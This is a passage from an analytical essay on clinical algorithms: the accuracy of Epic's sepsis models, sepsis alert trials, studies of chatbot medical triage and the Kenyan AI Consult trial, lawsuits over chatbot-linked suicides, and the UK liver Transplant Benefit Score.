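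One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Those differences explain part of the gap between their results, but a definition based on billing codes does little to help a nurse decide which patient to check next.

Epic also objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within the range Epic recommended. The objection also can't explain the missed cases, because a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more. A spokesperson said the system had helped clinicians "save thousands of lives" and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked it to 4% lower sepsis mortality, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking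 Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Results at hospitals other than Michigan's varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, from slightly worse than chance to about what Epic had claimed. The model did worse in the hospitals where a good alert would be most useful. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

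### How many alarms for one case

The Michigan figures are enough to fill in every combination of alarm and illness:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The share of alarms that are correct, the positive predictive value (PPV), follows from three of the numbers in the study:

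PPV = (share with sepsis × sensitivity) / share flagged = (0.066 × 0.330) / 0.181 ≈ 0.12

Staff would therefore have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If the hospital had flagged 18% of stays at random, about 7% of the alarms would have been correct, so the model's alarms were correct about twice as often as random ones. The lack of an alarm was even less informative. Among patients the model didn't flag, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

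The count of eight favors the model because it treats an alarm as correct if it comes any time before sepsis develops, even days earlier. If staff rechecked patients each time the score passed 6, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

Many of the correct alarms were also for patients whom doctors were already treating. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alarms. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one such patient takes a little over six hours of work. That may be worthwhile for an illness that kills about one in seven hospital patients who have it, but the estimate assumes that staff stay equally careful through all 38 checks.

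People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes the figure to workload as well as to the model. If Michigan's staff had responded to a random 13% of flagged patients, they would have reached about 110 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 4%. Nurses may ignore alarms because most of the ones they have checked were false, not because they are careless. To get them to respond, a hospital has to send fewer alarms or make more of them correct.

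### TREWS and the problem of quick confirmation

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Scientific American reports that in its main evaluation, about 2,000 doctors and nurses at five hospitals used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters over two years. When TREWS raised an alert, a clinician was supposed to evaluate it and record whether sepsis was likely.

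Roy Adams and colleagues published the mortality results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the adjusted reduction in deaths as 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%. If quick confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients.

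The researchers called this an association. Nobody assigned patients at random to quick or slow confirmation, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert went unanswered may have had an overstretched care team, which can increase the risk of death with or without an alert.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts quickly. Another 1,000 are on overstretched wards, where 20% die and staff confirm only 40% quickly. Suppose also that confirmation has no effect on survival. Of the 1,200 patients with quick confirmation, 96 + 80 = 176 would die, or 14.7%. Of the other 800, 24 + 120 = 144 would die, or 18%. Quick confirmation would appear to reduce the death rate by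 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the real study.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many such differences as they could, so the example doesn't show that their result is false. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and it is hard to measure how busy a nurse was at four in the morning. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if clinicians confirmed alerts fastest for patients who were most obviously dying.

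Every patient in the comparison had a TREWS alert, so the study estimates the benefit of answering the alert promptly, not the benefit of installing TREWS. A hospital that installed TREWS might also be replacing an older alert. For example, the community hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians, had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria.

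People who retell the result often leave out these limits. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the research a trial and suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and doctors helped design it. That may be true, but the two systems have never been tested in the same way. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeated Johns Hopkins' claim that TREWS had already reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals, without saying what the 20% was measured against.

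### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

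In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each retrained it locally. They set each system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Correct alarms |
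|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one in every system. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old model's alarms were correct. The new model also raised correct alarms a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen. The old model's main weakness was in detecting sepsis before doctors acted on a suspicion.

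MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer there. The thresholds also differed. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. So hospitals can't rely on a figure from elsewhere, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

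Staff still get many false alarms. They would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all cases there, though many of the excluded patients may have been visibly ill on arrival.

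The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a clinician to do both, which helps to produce the evidence that the alert was correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The researchers did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

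### What the trials found

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert used a rule simple enough to apply by hand. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) covered five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. At first, the alerts were hidden on every ward. The researchers then made them visible on one group of wards after another, in random order, a design known as a stepped wedge.

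Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts and 3.1% when they couldn't. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. In a stepped-wedge trial like this one, visible alerts come mostly in the later months, so the adjustment has to separate their effect from everything else that changed. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of patients were admitted with Covid-19 when alerts were visible, compared with 5.2% when they weren't. Critical Care Reviews considers the mortality result sensitive to how the researchers modelled such changes. If the adjusted figure is right, the alerts prevented one death for every 206 patients screened.

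Visible alerts also led to more treatment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. Those with visible alerts were also more likely to receive new antibiotics during their stay. Across all patients, kidney failure that needed dialysis or similar treatment was more common with visible alerts, as was bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which often follows antibiotics. The trial can't show that the extra treatment caused these harms, but a false alarm can harm a patient, as well as waste a nurse's time, if it leads to drugs or fluids the patient doesn't need.

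Trials of machine-learning alerts have been smaller, and most measured how quickly or thoroughly staff treated patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which a warning sent to doctors and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more of the following four weeks alive and out of hospital, 24.1 days compared with 22.5. An alert tested in a trial in Thailand increased the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but cut the median time by only four minutes.

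Other trials found no benefit or were too small to detect one. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a stepped-wedge trial of a machine-learning alert for septic shock in which 39.0% of patients received the intended early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, researchers paged clinicians about patients who were likely to miss recommended treatment. More patients received the full treatment, but 8.4% died with paging and 8.3% without it. The trial had only 1,377 patients, so its result is compatible with roughly three more or three fewer deaths per hundred patients, and it could have missed an effect as large as the one reported for TREWS.

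Language models have also been used in sepsis care, but for a different purpose. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) used a language model to check doctors' records against the US government's standard for sepsis treatment and give the doctors rapid feedback. According to Clinical Trials Arena, 82.9% of doctors who received the feedback met the standard, compared with 70.1% of those who didn't, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

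### Lives saved and lives lost

Much larger claims about survival usually come from comparing periods before and after a hospital installed an alert. IBTimes UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital* reports that Tampa General Hospital credits a system built with Palantir, the company behind Maven, with saving nearly 900 lives in four years and halving sepsis deaths since 2021. The article doesn't mention a comparison group, and 2021 was a pandemic year, which could make any later period look better.

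*Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients from four groups of National Health Service hospitals in England, three of which had introduced sepsis screening tools. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the tools were introduced. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, though pooling doesn't remove any bias the studies share.

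It is reasonable to claim that some alerts get patients treated sooner, and this has likely saved some lives, though how many is unknown. Randomised evidence of fewer deaths comes mainly from the Saudi trial, which tested a three-item rule and found the reduction only after adjustment. TREWS and the two Epic models have no comparable evidence, so figures such as 900 lives saved or 20% fewer deaths are estimates by hospitals or developers.

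Deaths caused by alerts are just as hard to count. The first Epic model missed 1,709 cases at Michigan, but doctors can recognise sepsis without software, so these cases can't all be counted as deaths. A missed case causes a death only if an alarm would have brought treatment in time to save the patient, or if the lack of an alarm led staff to dismiss signs they would otherwise have followed up. Either kind of death would appear in the hospital's records simply as a death from sepsis.

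## Chatbots that advise people on medical emergencies

A sepsis alert goes to a nurse or doctor who can check it against the patient's condition. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache may act on the answer before any clinician hears about the headache. Often the main question is whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor in the next few days, or not seek care at all. Doctors and nurses call this kind of sorting by urgency "triage".

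Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, and it can be fatal. Overtriage means recommending more, which wastes money and fills emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, so a low rate of undertriage is only impressive if overtriage is low too.

People were looking up symptoms online long before chatbots. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested these two older symptom checkers and two versions of ChatGPT on 37 emergency department cases. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 15 cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in eight, compared with five for Ada and seven for WebMD.

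### The Oxford study

Nobody in that comparison had to hold a conversation while deciding what to do. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being the patient in everyday medical scenarios. Three doctors had agreed unanimously on the best response to each of the ten scenarios. Participants chose one of five responses: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had considered, which the researchers checked against lists from four other doctors.

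The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious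 the situation was.

The scoring was strict. Choosing the emergency department when the doctors wanted an ambulance was marked just as wrong as choosing to stay in bed. But the same rule applied to every group, so strict scoring can't explain why the chatbots didn't help.

### Where the information got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
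| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, the model named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when it was given the whole scenario and in 69% of conversations with users, but users named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the model had to rely on a conversation, and by at least another 34 between the model's replies and the users' final answers.

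The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to explain the first loss. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for other explanations. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

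The second loss happened because users had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions or simulated patients instead of human users, and neither method would have revealed this problem. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3%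 of the time, clearly better than real people, and their results did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The study has two main limits. Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, so they were not frightened or in pain. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that companies have since replaced. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether the people using them will also do better.

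### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later, when it ran on a model called gpt-5-mini thinking, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, for a total of 960 queries. For each query, the chatbot had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

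ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. It chose the right level for 93.0% of the cases that could wait weeks, but it recommended a doctor's visit for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home. In 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies (51.6%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That last figure drew most of the attention. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' institution, warned that the tool may misdirect users "in a significant number of serious cases". But the 64 responses covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Across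 both sets, the undertriage rate was 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is the rate for emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't choose conditions in proportion to how often users have them.

The chatbot's explanations for its wrong answers are more informative than its error rate. In the asthma case, it correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing to breathe properly, but then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the most and least urgent cases may be under-represented in the training data, which would fit the earlier argument that models do worse on rare cases. But the chatbot recognised strokes, which are also extreme cases. This may be because the signs of a textbook stroke immediately show that it is an emergency, whereas the danger in asthma depends on how the patient's condition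 is changing.

A reassuring or alarming comment from a friend made little difference to the recommendation in clear cases. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time with such a comment and 3.3% without one. Only about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

### Objections to the test

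In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test resembled an exam. The chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D, using only the information in the message, and couldn't ask questions, which isn't how people use chatbots. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region, so they ran similar experiments on other models.

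One experiment gave each model an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. When they could answer in their own words, both recommended it all 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own scenario in that experiment. When they tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on the 60 original vignettes, the advantage of free text disappeared. The models chose an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time in the original exam format and 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. On the four emergency vignettes, the undertriage rate was 17% in the exam format and 50% in free text. In every free-text error on these vignettes, the model recommended getting care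 the same day, which was scored as too slow.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results support their conclusion that the measured rate depends heavily on the format and on how researchers convert a written answer into a letter. They admit that they can't fully separate a change in what a model recommends from a change in how someone scores it. But their results aren't very reassuring about emergencies. In free text, which is closer to normal use, half of the answers to the emergency cases did not send the patient to hospital immediately. Changing the format can't settle whether same-day care is soon enough for a severe asthma attack, which is a medical question.

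*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for somewhat newer models on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 responses per model to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. The rates ranged from 8% to 22%, so the choice of chatbot can matter. All three rates are lower than 52%, but they don't show how much the models have improved because the questions were different.

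Even a low undertriage rate would affect many people. OpenAI reported in January that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency, an undertriage rate of 8% would affect 3,200 people a day, and a rate of 52% would affect about 20,800. Some of these people would go to hospital despite the chatbot's advice, and some would have stayed at home even if they hadn't asked it.

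### AI Consult in Kenya

The strongest evidence that a language model can help comes from clinics where a trained person talks to the patient. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study. When an officer fills in a field such as diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record so far to the model. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can choose to read. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can still ignore the advice.

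*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved AI then rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These numbers imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

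The physicians rated the visits from their records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and several of its employees co-wrote it, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

The warnings did little good in the first weeks, when 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached its staff, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they compared with others. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. A hospital that bought similar software without doing this work could expect less benefit.

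Two patients whose cases staff reported to Penda's safety system died during the study. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. In the background, the software had produced red warnings recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but nobody could see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool recommended giving oxygen, but red warnings weren't reliably visible yet, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable. Red warnings appeared at some point in nearly half of all visits, so a warning before a death proves little by itself. These cases are more persuasive because the warnings concerned the right organs.

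Most patients at such clinics recover whatever care they receive, which makes a health benefit hard to detect. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured outcomes more carefully in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

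After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. The model cost four cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, avoiding one failure cost about eight dollars in fees, excluding staff training.

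Clinicians wrote clearly better notes when they had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better clinical decision-making, although the experts were again judging what clinicians had written. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and found the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them.

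Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that AI Consult had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A missed heart defect might not cause any obvious problem within 14 days, so catching one could help a child a great deal without improving the trial's main result.

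GPT-4o helped more in the Nairobi study than in the Oxford study, though the two studies measured different things. In Nairobi, a clinician examined the patient, decided what to record and knew enough to judge the reply, whereas patients in the Oxford study had to do all of this themselves.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Some people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts that they haven't told anyone else. Several families have sued OpenAI after a relative died by suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The parent in Washenko (2026), *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, claims instead that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent a death. That claim depends on the chatbot having had a duty to protect the user.

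The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, are suing OpenAI. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about life and death, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days after their son asked it about ending his life. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helps to represent the family, announced the case in October along with two other new suits against OpenAI. No court has yet tested the family's allegations.

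An OpenAI spokesperson, responding to a different suit, over an accidental drug overdose, told CNA that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and direct users to real-world help. The parents in that case want the court to award damages and pause ChatGPT Health.

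The test by Ramaswamy and colleagues gives some independent evidence about those safeguards as they were in January 2026. The researchers wrote 14 messages from people with suicidal thoughts and sent each in 16 variants. A banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline, appeared for only four of the 14. It appeared more reliably for a person who had no specific method in mind than for people who did. For one patient it appeared all 16 times, but it never appeared when the researchers added normal laboratory results to his message, even though such results don't make a suicidal person safer.

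In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that his estate's federal suit duplicated the one his mother's estate had brought in a California court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge allowed both suits to proceed. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

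If a case reaches a decision on liability, OpenAI may not be able to blame the chatbot. The overdose suit cites a California law that stops AI companies from claiming in their defense that a chatbot caused harm autonomously. The law is close to what Timaite and Castelle want when they warn against "agency washing".

The lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicides. With so many users, some would take their own lives regardless of what a chatbot told them, and the lawsuits leave out any deaths that chatbots helped prevent. But a court can examine one person's conversations in full and compare them with the rest of that person's life, which a test with invented patients can't do.

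### Library or adviser?

Gopnik and Farrell argue that a chatbot gives its users access to what other people have written, much as a library does. The Oxford results partly fit this view. The models were far better at identifying relevant conditions, which depends on medical knowledge, than at identifying what the patient should do. People who used an ordinary search engine or website did at least as well as those who used a chatbot.

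Unlike a library, ChatGPT Health tells a particular user whether to go to hospital tonight. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI said that one of the product's purposes was to recommend how urgently to follow up with a clinician. A user who asks about the symptoms of meningitis wants information, but when she adds in the same conversation that her son has a stiff neck and a fever, she wants advice. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care doesn't change what she wants or how she is likely to use the answer.

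An adviser needs to ask questions, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Chatbots can do some of this. In experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers recommended more urgent care if the patient found or reported something further. That can help a user who can check and reply, but may be little use to someone struggling to breathe.

A user who believes that the chatbot understands may leave out important details, expecting it to ask for them as a doctor would. She may also treat its tone as evidence that its answer is right. Bean and colleagues found two users who seemed to have relied on the chatbot as if it were a person, one of whom explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A doctor's confident tone is some evidence if she knows when she is unsure, but a language model can sound just as confident when its answer is wrong as when it is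 right. Farrell's interactionist account would predict this risk.

Two users are very little evidence, and many others in the same study made the opposite mistake by ignoring correct suggestions. One withheld information to test the model. So trusting chatbots too little is a danger as well as trusting them too much. People have trouble telling which answers deserve trust, and believing that the chatbot understands them makes this harder.

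A person who believes a chatbot understands their symptoms has reason to rely on its next answer after one good one. Yet in the Oxford study, two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who thought the chatbot had understood would have little reason to ask again or phone a doctor, as they might if they knew how much its advice could vary.

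## The score that ranks liver patients in the United Kingdom

People waiting for a liver in the United Kingdom can't ignore the score that determines who gets the next offer, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore its advice. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, counted 781 patients on the liver transplant list on 31 March 2025. In an earlier year, 69 people died waiting for a liver, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Moving one patient up the list moves others down, so a change to the score that saves one patient may lead to another's death.

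### From a donor to a ranked list

Until 2018, a liver went first to the transplant centre responsible for the donor's area. Doctors there chose the recipient, mainly by how badly each patient needed a transplant. On 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with one national list for livers from donors who die of a brain injury. When a donor dies because the heart stops, the liver still goes to a nearby centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the national scheme covers about half of all donor livers.

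The score applies to only some of the patients on the national list. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* sets out the order. Super-urgent patients, who won't live long without a transplant, come first, followed by several small groups, such as patients with hepatoblastoma, a rare childhood cancer. A computer then uses the score to rank adults with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. About one in ten of the livers that reach this stage, chosen at random, goes to adults with other conditions, for whom waiting time counts instead of the score.

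The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two models built from the national transplant records, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. Both are Cox regressions, a standard method in medical statistics. Such a model starts with the share S₀(t) of reference patients who are still alive after *t* years and adjusts it with a weighted total *s*, like the one in a simple risk score:

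S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(s)

A higher total means a shorter predicted life. Each patient gets two such curves, one with the transplant and one without it, and the score is the area between them over five years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S_with(t) − S_without(t)] dt

The score is the number of extra years, out of the next five, that a patient can expect to live because of the transplant. Since donors differ, the computer recalculates it for every liver.

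The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, but if her doctors turn the liver down, it goes to the next patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports a median of two such offers per patient, though one patient had 34. From March 2018 to September 2025, the ranking led to about 2,400 of the country's 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors.

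### A younger and an older patient

Suppose one liver suits two invented patients, aged 30 and 62. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has a constant death rate *h*, so the expected number of years lived within a limit of *T* years is

(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The younger patient's rate is 0.20 a year without a transplant, so about 18% of such patients would die within a year. With a transplant, the rate is 0.02. The older patient is sicker, with a rate of 0.50 without a transplant (39% would die within a year) and 0.05 with one.

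Over five years, the younger patient can expect to live 4.8 years with the liver and 3.2 without it, for a score of 1.6. The older patient can expect 4.4 and 1.8, for a score of 2.6, and gets the liver. The order depends on the limit:

| Limit | Years gained, patient aged 30 | Years gained, patient aged 62 | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 | 2.6 | Older |
| 10 years | 4.7 | 5.9 | Older |
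| 20 years | 11.6 | 10.6 | Younger |
| None | 45 | 18 | Younger |

The five-year score counts less than 4% of what the younger patient stands to gain. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order of these two patients, because the younger one overtakes the older one only once the limit reaches between 16 and 17 years.

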